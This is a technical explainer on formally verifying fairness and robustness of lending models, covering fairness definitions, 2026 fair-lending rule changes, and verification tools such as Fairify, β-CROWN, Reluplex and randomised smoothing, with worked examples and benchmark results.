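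Requiring equal approval rates addresses that objection but doesn't account for whether applicants can repay. If more members of one group would default, a lender can equalise the rates only by refusing people who would repay or by lending to people who wouldn't. A compromise is to compare applicants in the same risk class, such as those with similar incomes, but the result depends on how we define the class. Among applicants with incomes below 30, the loan tree approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Among applicants with the same income and contract length, it approves both groups at the same rate, as would any model that uses only those two attributes.

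Another option is to compare the model's mistakes. Under *equalised odds*, the model must approve the same share of people who would repay in each group, and the same share of people who would default. Suppose it approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
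| Approved and would default | 4 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates aren't, and neither is the meaning of an approval. No cleverer model can avoid this. Let b be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people whom the model approves, and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. The approval rate is

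bt + (1 − b)f

If the share of applicants who would repay (b) differs between the groups, but the approval rates for repayers (t) and defaulters (f) are the same in both, the groups' overall approval rates can be equal only if t = f, meaning the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The ratio of repayers to defaulters among approved applicants, bt / ((1 − b)f), also differs between the groups unless the model never approves a defaulter. Hurlin and colleagues credit Kleinberg and others (2017) and Chouldechova (2017) with showing that some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible.

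Hurlin and colleagues also cite a study by Kozodoi and others that recommends equal error rates (equalised odds) for credit scoring, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. But lenders see repayment only for people who received loans. To prove equalised odds, a lender would need a population model that also predicts whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Causal definitions of fairness depend on why a group fares worse. As Drews describes them, a decision is fair if its causes are attributes that everyone agrees are suitable. If group B has shorter contracts because of past discrimination, some people would object to using contract length, while others would accept it as evidence about repayment. A verifier can check a model against either view but can't show which view is right.

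### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. For many years, its regulations also covered *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended this coverage with a rule issued on April 22, 2026. According to the bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The official notice, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), gives an effective date of July 21, 2026.

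Under this reading of ECOA, attribute independence is the closest match to what a lender would need to prove, but it doesn't rule out discrimination through proxies. As the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, neutral criteria still count as discrimination if a lender designs or applies them intending to disadvantage a protected group, but a proof about a model can't establish what its designers intended.

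Group outcomes still matter for some lenders. The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, or state laws on disparate impact, according to the law-firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). But federal enforcement has weakened. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the CFPB's rule on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Theirs is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

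The February 2024 text of the EU AI Act, as quoted by Hurlin and colleagues, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", partly because they may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination". This concern covers unequal effects as well as direct use of a protected attribute. But the Act sets no minimum ratio between groups' approval rates, so it doesn't give lenders a ready-made group-fairness property to verify.

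The conflict between definitions is also being argued in court. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The adjusted tree in the FairSquare experiments used a protected attribute in a similar way, though the attribute was sex rather than race. Neutralising a proxy for every applicant can also narrow a gap between groups, and the resulting model can still be proved to satisfy attribute independence.

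## Can fairness be proved for a neural network?

Verifiers can prove attribute independence for small neural networks. On networks with up to a few hundred neurons, they have mostly found violations or run out of time.

A network that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input satisfies the property automatically, like a tree with no test on sex, although it may still use proxies for it. A lender needs a verifier if the network does take the attribute, or if the property should also cover applicants who differ slightly in other ways.

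### Running the network twice

Here is a tiny network that decides on loans from income x (in thousands), number of children k, and sex s, recorded as 0 for women and 1 for men:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 40 + 10s)
h₂ = ReLU(k − 2)
y = h₁ − 5h₂ − 5

The network approves the loan if y is above zero. To check attribute independence, we write the equations twice, marking the second applicant's variables with a prime, and add three conditions:

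- x = x′ and k = k′
- s = 0 and s′ = 1
- one of y and y′ is above zero, and the other isn't

This is the self-composition described earlier, written out for a network. A solver might return an income of 40 and one child. For a woman, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so y is −5, a refusal. For a man, h₁′ is 10, so y′ is 5, an approval.

The second copy makes the search much harder. A ReLU unit is either inactive (its output is zero) or active. Once a solver has fixed each unit as active or inactive, only linear arithmetic remains, which is easy. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and two copies of the network have up to 2²ⁿ. For 50 units, the number rises from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰.

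Solvers can rule out many combinations of cases early when the inputs are near a single applicant, as in a local robustness check, because most units then stay in one case. They can rule out fewer across the whole input space, where many more units could be in either case.

### Fairify

Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fairify*, get around this by dividing the input space into parts small enough that many neurons drop out. Their tool takes these steps:

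1. It removes the final sigmoid function. The signs of y and y′ are enough to compare the two decisions.
2. It cuts every attribute with a wide range into shorter intervals. Each combination of intervals is one part. The protected attribute has to keep its full range, or the search would miss pairs that fall in different parts.
3. For each part, it computes limits on each neuron's total and deletes neurons that can never become active there. In the tiny network, it could delete h₁ wherever income is at most 30, and h₂ wherever there are at most two children. These deletions don't change any decision in that part.
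4. It gives two copies of the reduced network to Z3, with a limit of 100 seconds.
5. If Z3 finds no answer, the tool also deletes neurons that probably don't matter, judging by 1,000 simulated inputs, and tries for another 100 seconds.

The last step is risky because a neuron that stayed inactive in every simulation might become active for a real applicant. A proof that relies on it therefore holds only for the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying in place of the original. Their results rarely depend on this step, which produced only 48 of the 2,886 answers for individual parts in the main experiment.

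A violation in one part refutes the property for the whole network, whereas a proof requires every part to pass.

Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where people share data and models. The networks predicted whether a bank's customers would open a term deposit, whether German borrowers were good credit risks, or whether people in the Adult census data had high incomes. The protected attributes in the main results were age, sex and race respectively. When they ran Z3 on the original networks, without division or deletion, it settled only one of the 25 within 30 hours.

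With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 networks and left six undecided. Biswas and Rajan then gave those six an hour each, with smaller parts and more solver time, and found violations in another three. In total, Fairify found violations in 22 networks (88%), left three undecided (12%) and proved none fair. Biswas and Rajan describe networks with violations as "verified", so a reader could easily mistake their main result for 19 proofs of fairness.

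Fairify did prove the property for many individual parts. These are the totals from the 30-minute runs:

| Data | Networks | Parts tried | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8 | 1,559 of 4,080 | 1,120 | 399 | 40 |
| German credit | 5 | 456 of 1,005 | 208 | 228 | 20 |
| Adult census | 12 | 1,005 of 192,000 | 407 | 524 | 74 |

One German credit network passed the fairness check in 199 of the 201 parts of its input space. A lender could use the network for applicants in those parts and have staff decide on applicants in the other two. But the network is right only 71% of the time, about as often as a model that classifies every applicant as a good risk.

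A complete proof can be far from practical for the Adult networks. Fairify tried ten parts of one such network in half an hour. At that pace, trying all 16,000 would take about 33 days on one computer, although several computers could share the work.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. Fairify refuted fairness for the largest network, which had 318 neurons, after deleting an average of about 91% of them in each part of the input space. A network with only 40 neurons, arranged in more layers, remained undecided after an hour because Fairify could delete only about a fifth of its neurons.

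### Checking applicants and measuring violations

In one of Fairify's counterexamples, two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week differ only in race but get different income predictions. Few lenders will ever see such a pair, so other researchers check fairness for people in real data or measure how much of the input space is affected.

In *FairNNV* (2024), Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested nine networks with 11 to 202 neurons, checking 100 randomly chosen people for each. When only the protected attribute could change, 84% to 89% of people in the Adult and bank data passed, and 74% to 77% in the German data. Checking each set of 100 took less than a second. But this check hardly needs a verifier if the protected attribute has only two recorded values, because running the network with each value gives the answer.

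FairNNV is more useful when numerical attributes may also vary slightly. It computes every output the network can produce for such variations, and this took up to several minutes per network. The share of people who passed the fairness check fell as the permitted variation grew.

Tumlin and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises a network if a second model can infer a person's sex from its predictions. This improved group statistics such as the ratio of approval rates, but the share of people who passed FairNNV's check generally fell. The researchers suspect that the training fails to generalise to parts of the input space with little data. Another possible reason is that narrowing a gap between groups can require treating similar individuals differently, as it did for the adjusted tree in the FairSquare experiments.

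*NNV3* (2026) presents a newer version of the tool. For networks trained on the Adult dataset, 87% to 89% of people passed a check that changed only the protected attribute, and each check took less than a second. The paper still leaves group fairness for future work.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models Using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measures fairness violations directly, as do the tools FairQuant and DeepGemini. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, and each region gets one decision. The method computes which regions get a chosen decision for each value of the protected attribute, then measures the areas where the two sets of regions don't overlap. Weighting those areas by how common each kind of person is gives the share of people affected. On the Adult data, changes to training reduced unfairness by 65.4% on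 average, with little loss of accuracy.

### Confident decisions only

A model that does not use sex can still violate a fairness property that allows small differences in ordinary attributes. Suppose the property requires the same decision for a man and a woman whose incomes differ by at most 1. The loan tree does not use sex, but among applicants with short contracts, it refuses a woman with an income of 29.5 and gives a high loan to a man with an income of 30. Any model with a decision boundary in a continuous attribute fails in the same way.

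Athavale and colleagues solve this as they did for global robustness, by covering only decisions made with confidence above a threshold κ:

∀x, x′: (xₚ ≠ x′ₚ, |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every j ≠ p, and conf(f(x)) > κ) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

To check this, they put two copies of a network into Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. Marabou can't handle the function that turns scores into probabilities, so they replaced it with straight-line segments. They tested networks with up to 50 neurons. The COMPAS data below concern criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

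| Data | Protected attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | violation | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | violation | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

The German credit proofs are the strongest. With two possible decisions, confidence falls to 0.5 only on the decision boundary, so these proofs cover every applicant who isn't exactly on it. But the German credit network, too, is right only 71% of the time.

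The Adult network may similarly have passed the test of global robustness at thresholds above 0.5 because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. A network that passes at every such threshold can hardly have a decision boundary in its continuous attributes. The Adult network is 77% accurate, and predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate.

The main weakness of the confidence threshold is that it leaves borderline applicants unprotected, although a small effect of sex or race is most likely to change the decision for them. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* defends the threshold on the grounds that organisations often don't act on low-confidence outputs. That is reasonable if a bank sends borderline cases to its staff, but not if it acts on every output. The COMPAS proof for ethnicity covers only people for whom the network's confidence is above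 99.9%.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere passes without being fair. They reply that such a network is undesirable anyway, because its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. However, a network's confidence can be lowered without changing any of its decisions. If the scores for approval and refusal differ by 4, the network's confidence is about 98%. Halving all the weights and biases in the last layer reduces it to about 88%. An unfair network that failed at a threshold of 0.9 could pass after this change. A lender should therefore check that the confidence levels are accurate before relying on such a proof.

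### Stating the property in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express these two-copy properties directly. Biswas and Rajan tried to run their fairness queries on existing verifiers such as Marabou through a shared interface, but the interface accepted only a single network input.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, the user marks the second copy of the network as "equal-to" the first, and Roy and colleagues require both copies to refer to the same model file. The user can then write conditions that relate the two applicants to each other, such as equal incomes, and conditions that relate the two decisions.

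This can save work in the tiny network above, where h₂ depends only on the number of children, which is the same for both applicants. A solver that uses this fact doesn't have to consider separate cases for h₂ and h₂′. Another declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights. A lender could use it to check whether retraining has changed any decisions.

Verifier developers have adopted the format quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that all the test sets in the main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Four other test sets were available only in that format, including one on monotonicity in aircraft collision-avoidance networks. But none of the contest's 30 test sets was about fairness, so the results give little idea of how well the leading verifiers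 would handle a lender's question.

### How large are ordinary networks?

Networks for tables of data can be quite small. The 16 from Kaggle had between 23 and 318 neurons, and Fairify found a violation in every one. Fairness verifiers can therefore already find violations in some networks of ordinary size. It is less clear whether they could prove that a network of that size is fair, because a proof has to cover every part of the input space. A lender's network may also be larger than those on Kaggle.

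Robustness verifiers work on larger networks than fairness verifiers do. The 2026 contest included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each question concerned small changes to one image.

Recent fairness tools still face the same difficulty. PyFair, described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), runs two copies of a network on an actual pair of applicants and records which case each neuron falls into. It then uses a solver to search for pairs that lead to other combinations of cases. If it checks every combination without finding an unfair pair, this proves that the network is fair, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that it remains the main obstacle.

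*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with a network that is fair before training. Fairify proved attribute independence for these starting networks over the entire input space, on every data set tried. Those proofs don't cover the trained networks, whose fairness the experiments measured by testing.

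## How does a verifier prove that a neural network is robust?

A verifier proves local robustness by calculating how much a network's scores can change when the input changes slightly. If no permitted change to the input can make another decision score higher than the original one, the network is robust around that input. Fast methods overestimate how much the scores can change, so a verifier often has to divide the problem into cases and repeat the calculation for each.

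### The smallest margin

Suppose a network makes decision c for an applicant x₀, and the box around x₀ allows each attribute to change by up to ε. For every other decision j, the verifier has to show that

(score of c at x) − (score of j at x) > 0 for every x in the box

The left-hand side is the margin of c over j. The verifier therefore needs the smallest margin in the box, or at least a positive lower bound on it. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat the subtraction as one more layer of the network, which leaves a single output to bound.

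As in the fairness checks, the difficulty comes from ReLU units that could be active or inactive. The verifier first finds lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each unit's total input. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the unit stays in one case throughout the box. Otherwise, the unit is undecided, and an exact description has to cover both cases.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much time a verifier saves by computing the limits for a small box instead of the whole input space. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image with the box and 58 seconds with the whole input space.

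### A worked example

Here is a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the network approves an applicant if y is at most 0.6. At x = 0, y is 0, so it approves the applicant. To prove that this approval is robust to changes in x of up to 1, we have to show that y is at most 0.6 for every x between −1 and 1.

A graph of y against x shows that the property is true. y is 0 for negative x, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. But nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of units, so a verifier needs another method.

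The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

1. x is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 is between −1.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is at most the highest value of the first unit minus the lowest value of the second, or 1 − 0 = 1.

This limit is too high to prove the property. It combines values that can't occur together, since the first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5.

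We can do better by keeping x in the formulas and replacing each unit with a straight line:

1. The first unit increases y, so we need a line above it. The tightest joins its values at the two ends, 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. This gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.
2. The second unit reduces y, so we need a line below it. Any line α(x − 0.5) works if the slope α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ 0.5x − 0.25.
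3. Subtracting gives y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − (0.5x − 0.25) = 0.75.

The limit depends on the slope α. With α = 0, the limit is 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches 1 at x = 1. With α = 1, it is 1 − 0.5x, which reaches 1.5 at x = −1. The best choice is α = 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.75, still above 0.6.

The last step is to split on the sign of x:

- If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so y = 0.
- If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs exactly x. The second is still undecided, but we can now use a slope of 1, so ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ x − 0.5. This gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

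The two cases cover every x, and y is at most 0.5 in both, which proves the property. We had to change the second unit's slope, because the old slope of 0.5 would have left the limit at 0.75, but we didn't have to split the unit.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation extends these calculations to many layers. Interval arithmetic works forwards from the input. CROWN, the linear method that Wang and colleagues build on, works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with a line, above or below depending on the sign of the unit's weight. The result is a formula in the totals entering that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a formula that contains only the inputs:

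margin ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b

The smallest value of the right-hand side in the box is its value at x₀ minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). The verifier finds the limits l and u for each unit by running the same procedure on that unit's total instead of the margin.

A later version adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each one slightly in the direction that improves the limit, much as networks are trained. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true limit, so stopping early can make the limit looser but never wrong.

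### Branch and bound

If the limit is too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, as mixed-integer solvers do on tree ensembles, but computes the limits by bound propagation. It splits an undecided unit into its two cases and computes a new limit for each. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the search as ending when the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample in one.

A verifier can also split the input range. Interval arithmetic alone proves the example if we divide x into five ranges, one from −1 to 0.6 and four of width 0.1 from 0.6 to 1. For x between 0.7 and 0.8, for instance, the first unit outputs at most 0.8 and the second at least 0.2, so y is at most 0.6. The number of ranges multiplies as attributes are added. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLU units for larger networks.

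Splitting a unit creates a condition that ordinary bound propagation can't use. In the example, when the first unit is inactive and the second is active, y = 0 − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x, which reaches 1.5 at x = −1. But an active second unit means that x − 0.5 is at least 0, so we can add any positive multiple β of x − 0.5 without making the upper limit on y too low. With β = 1, the limit becomes (0.5 − x) + (x − 0.5) = 0, which settles the case.

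No input belongs to this case, because x would have to be both negative and at least 0.5. Without the multiplier, a verifier could split every unit and still get a limit of 1.5 for this empty case. In such a small network, it could shorten the range of x instead, but a condition on a unit deep in a network usually doesn't shorten the range of any one attribute.

Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, optimises these multipliers along with the slopes. They compared it with an older verifier that used a linear-programming solver to compute limits, on 100 robustness questions about an image classifier with an hour for each:

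| Limits from | Rule for choosing units | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | older | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | older | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | newer | 118 seconds | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN is faster because it can process many cases together on a graphics processor. It examined hundreds of times as many branches in a fraction of the time. The newer rule tries out the most promising splits before choosing one, which more than halved the number of branches. Researchers are still looking for better rules, including in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026).

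### Exact solving and cutting planes

A mixed-integer solver can also find the exact answer. Let h be the output of the first unit and z a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The unit then becomes four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x
- h ≤ z and h ≤ x + 1 − z

These constraints force h to equal x when z is 1 and to equal 0 when z is 0. Tjeng and colleagues use one variable like z for each undecided unit and none for the others. On one digit classifier, their verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for the rest.

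The solver starts by letting z take fractional values. In the example, this allows a false solution with x = 0.5, z = 0.75 and h = 0.75, where the second unit outputs 0 and y is 0.75. The solver could now split on z, or it could add a cutting plane, an extra inequality that excludes false solutions but no real ones. Here, y ≤ 0.5z is a valid cutting plane because y is 0 when z is 0 and at most 0.5 when z is 1. It excludes the false solution, where y is 0.75 but 0.5z is only 0.375. Since z can't exceed 1, the inequality also proves that y is at most 0.5 without any splitting.

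This cut nearly restates the answer, but in a large network a cut usually relates only a few units in a much longer calculation. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues get cuts from a mixed-integer solver and use them in bound propagation. The solver may not find any in time if the network is large, so in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), Zhou, Brix and colleagues derive cuts from cases that the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has proved the property whenever units 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so the verifier can add z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 everywhere else in the search. If the proof only required unit 3 to be inactive, the cut becomes z₃ = 1, which excludes more cases.

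The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines all these methods. Its name refers to the slopes α and the multipliers β. It runs bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adds both kinds of cut to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver, starting from the bounds found by propagation.

### What "unknown" means

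The methods differ in what happens when they fail to prove a property. Here are their results for three versions of the example, each with a different maximum for y:

| Method | Limit on y | At most 0.8 | At most 0.6 | At most 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear limits | 0.75 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | proved | proved | counterexample |

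With linear bounds, the verifier returns "unknown" for both the true property y ≤ 0.6 and the false property y ≤ 0.4. Branch and bound refutes the false property by finding a counterexample such as x = 0.5, where y = 0.5.

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, and running CROWN for longer doesn't change its result. Mixed-integer solving and branch and bound with β-CROWN are sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic, so running them for longer may resolve a query that first came back unknown.

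Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 200 images of handwritten digits. For one network, CROWN took 0.1 seconds per image and proved robustness for only 1% of the images. β-CROWN with branch and bound took 21 seconds per image and proved it for 70.5%. For another 23.5%, the network misclassified the image or an attack found a counterexample. The remaining 6% were undecided.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

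In 2017, most verifiers could handle only tiny networks, some with 10 or 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks with 300 by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear equations and inequalities. It starts with values that violate some of the conditions and fixes the violations one at a time.

For example, take a network with output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and look for an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. It raises the output to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to match. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 and then x as well. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. All the conditions now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without considering separate cases. In the experiments, it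 split a unit into cases only after five repairs to it.

Katz and colleagues tested 45 prototype networks for steering drones away from other aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Reluplex proved the earlier example property, about "clear of conflict" advice, on all 42 networks tested for it, taking about 11 minutes per network on average.

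Other properties were much harder. One proof about a single network took about 50 hours and another about 28, while a third attempt timed out. The 50-hour proof needed 548,496 splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations. Reluplex also found a counterexample to one property after 11 hours, confirming a fault that simulations had revealed.

Reluplex took much longer to prove local robustness when the box was larger. Around one input, it took 6 seconds to prove robustness for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

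Katz and Barrett later worked on Marabou, the solver used for the confidence-based fairness proofs (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The 2026 contest still used the collision-avoidance networks, and its time limit averaged about two minutes per question.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's units at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times, run the network f on each noisy copy and take the most common answer. This defines a new model g, an averaged version of f:

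g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + noise)

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each attribute. A small change to x only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer has a large enough majority. If f gives the answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g gives the same answer at every distance less than

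R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here, Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 copies get the same answer. We can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.989, which gives a radius of about 0.57. If the majority is too small, the procedure abstains.

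The guarantee is therefore statistical. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a lender that issued 10,000 certificates should expect at most about ten to be wrong.

A certificate also applies only to g, so the original network f may still change its answer within the radius. To rely on the certificate, the lender would have to use g for its decisions, which means running f many times for each applicant and sometimes getting no answer. In one test on photographs, g abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image and on 1% when it used 10,000.

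The method works with any network, however large, which is its main advantage. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' model classified 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

However, R is hard to compare with ε because it is a straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). An ImageNet picture contains about 150,000 numbers. If they all change by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 limits each change to about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level.

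Researchers often score these models by their average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises this practice. One problem is that R grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a model that approves everyone has an infinite radius for every applicant it correctly approves.

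## Why does robustness remain hard to prove for deep networks?

Proving robustness for deep networks is NP-hard. Each unit whose state remains undecided can double the number of cases to check, and fast methods lose precision that no tuning can recover. The best verifiers of 2026 can still settle most of the robustness questions in their field's annual contest, including some about networks with millions of parameters (learned weights and biases). But each proof usually covers only tiny changes to one input, and those changes may matter little in practice.

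### A logic puzzle inside a network

The 3-SAT puzzles used to show why tree ensembles are hard to verify can also be encoded as ReLU networks. The 2026 VNN-COMP contest had a test set of 100 such networks, called SAT ReLU. According to Ladner and colleagues, a puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v units, and two outputs. One output shows whether every clause is satisfied, and the other whether every input is a valid true or false value.

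Take the clauses "v₁ or v₂ or v₃" and "v₁ or not v₂ or not v₃" again, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here is one way to choose the weights:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃)
h₂ = ReLU(v₂ + v₃ − v₁ − 1)
y₁ = 1 − h₁ − h₂

If all three variables are 0, the first clause fails and h₁ is 1. If v₁ is 0 and the others are 1, the second clause fails and h₂ is 1. For all other combinations of 0s and 1s, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. So y₁ is 1 exactly when both clauses hold.

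However, a network also accepts values between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, both units output 0 and y₁ is 1. This would "solve" every 3-SAT puzzle, including the impossible ones, because three half-met conditions add up to 1.5. The second output, y₂, rules out such answers. It adds up the following expression for every variable v:

ReLU(v) − ReLU(2v − 1)

This is 0 when v is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

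The verifier has to prove that no input between 0 and 1 gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is true exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, so verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

Half of the contest's 100 puzzles had solutions. Four tools settled all 100, with about 100 seconds allowed for each puzzle. Another tool, NNV, found all 50 solutions but couldn't prove that any of the other 50 puzzles had none. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so we can't use it to predict which trained networks will be hard to verify.

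### Where fast methods stop

Bound propagation is fast because it uses relaxations, which replace an exact description of each unit with a looser one that is easier to calculate with. The resulting loss of precision can grow with the network's depth.

Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate the range of a network's outputs because it ignores how intermediate values depend on each other. Suppose a and b both lie between 0 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives back a and b. (We can choose the biases so that every unit stays active.) Interval arithmetic puts a + b between 0 and 2 and a − b between −1 and 1, but it doesn't account for the terms that cancel in the next layer. It therefore puts both final values between −0.5 and 1.5, a range twice as wide as the true one. After twenty such layers,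 the computed range is 1,024 times too wide.

The linear method avoids this error because it keeps the inputs in its formulas, where the terms cancel. But it has a limit of its own. In the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 0.5, but the best linear limit was 0.75. No better choice of lines can lower it. The tightest convex description of the first unit (one without dents or holes) is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At x = 0.5, the triangle allows an output of 0.75, while the second unit may output 0. Any method that relaxes each unit separately in this way has to accept that combination. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

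A convex description of both units together would give the exact answer of 0.5. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) criticises methods that treat units independently, and keeps some of the links between units by splitting a deep network into many two-layer problems. The cutting planes described earlier also link units. But an exact description of many units together can require exponentially many conditions, so in practice verifiers have to divide hard problems into cases.

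### How the cases multiply

A larger permitted change to the input usually leaves more units undecided, which multiplies the number of cases. It also loosens the limits on each unit. Verifiers can instead split the input range, which works well when there are only a few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, but doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs gives 10³⁰⁷² boxes.

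The number of undecided units depends on how the network computes its answer as well as on the answer itself. Suppose a unit's total z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always active and outputs z. We could replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

which also equals z but contains two undecided units. A contest test set called Relusplitter uses networks altered to have more undecided units without changing their outputs. The two best tools still settled all 120 questions, but Bright, a simpler branch-and-bound verifier, settled only 82.

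This also explains why parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Here are some of the results for alpha-beta-CROWN, the contest's winner:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice (artificial) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
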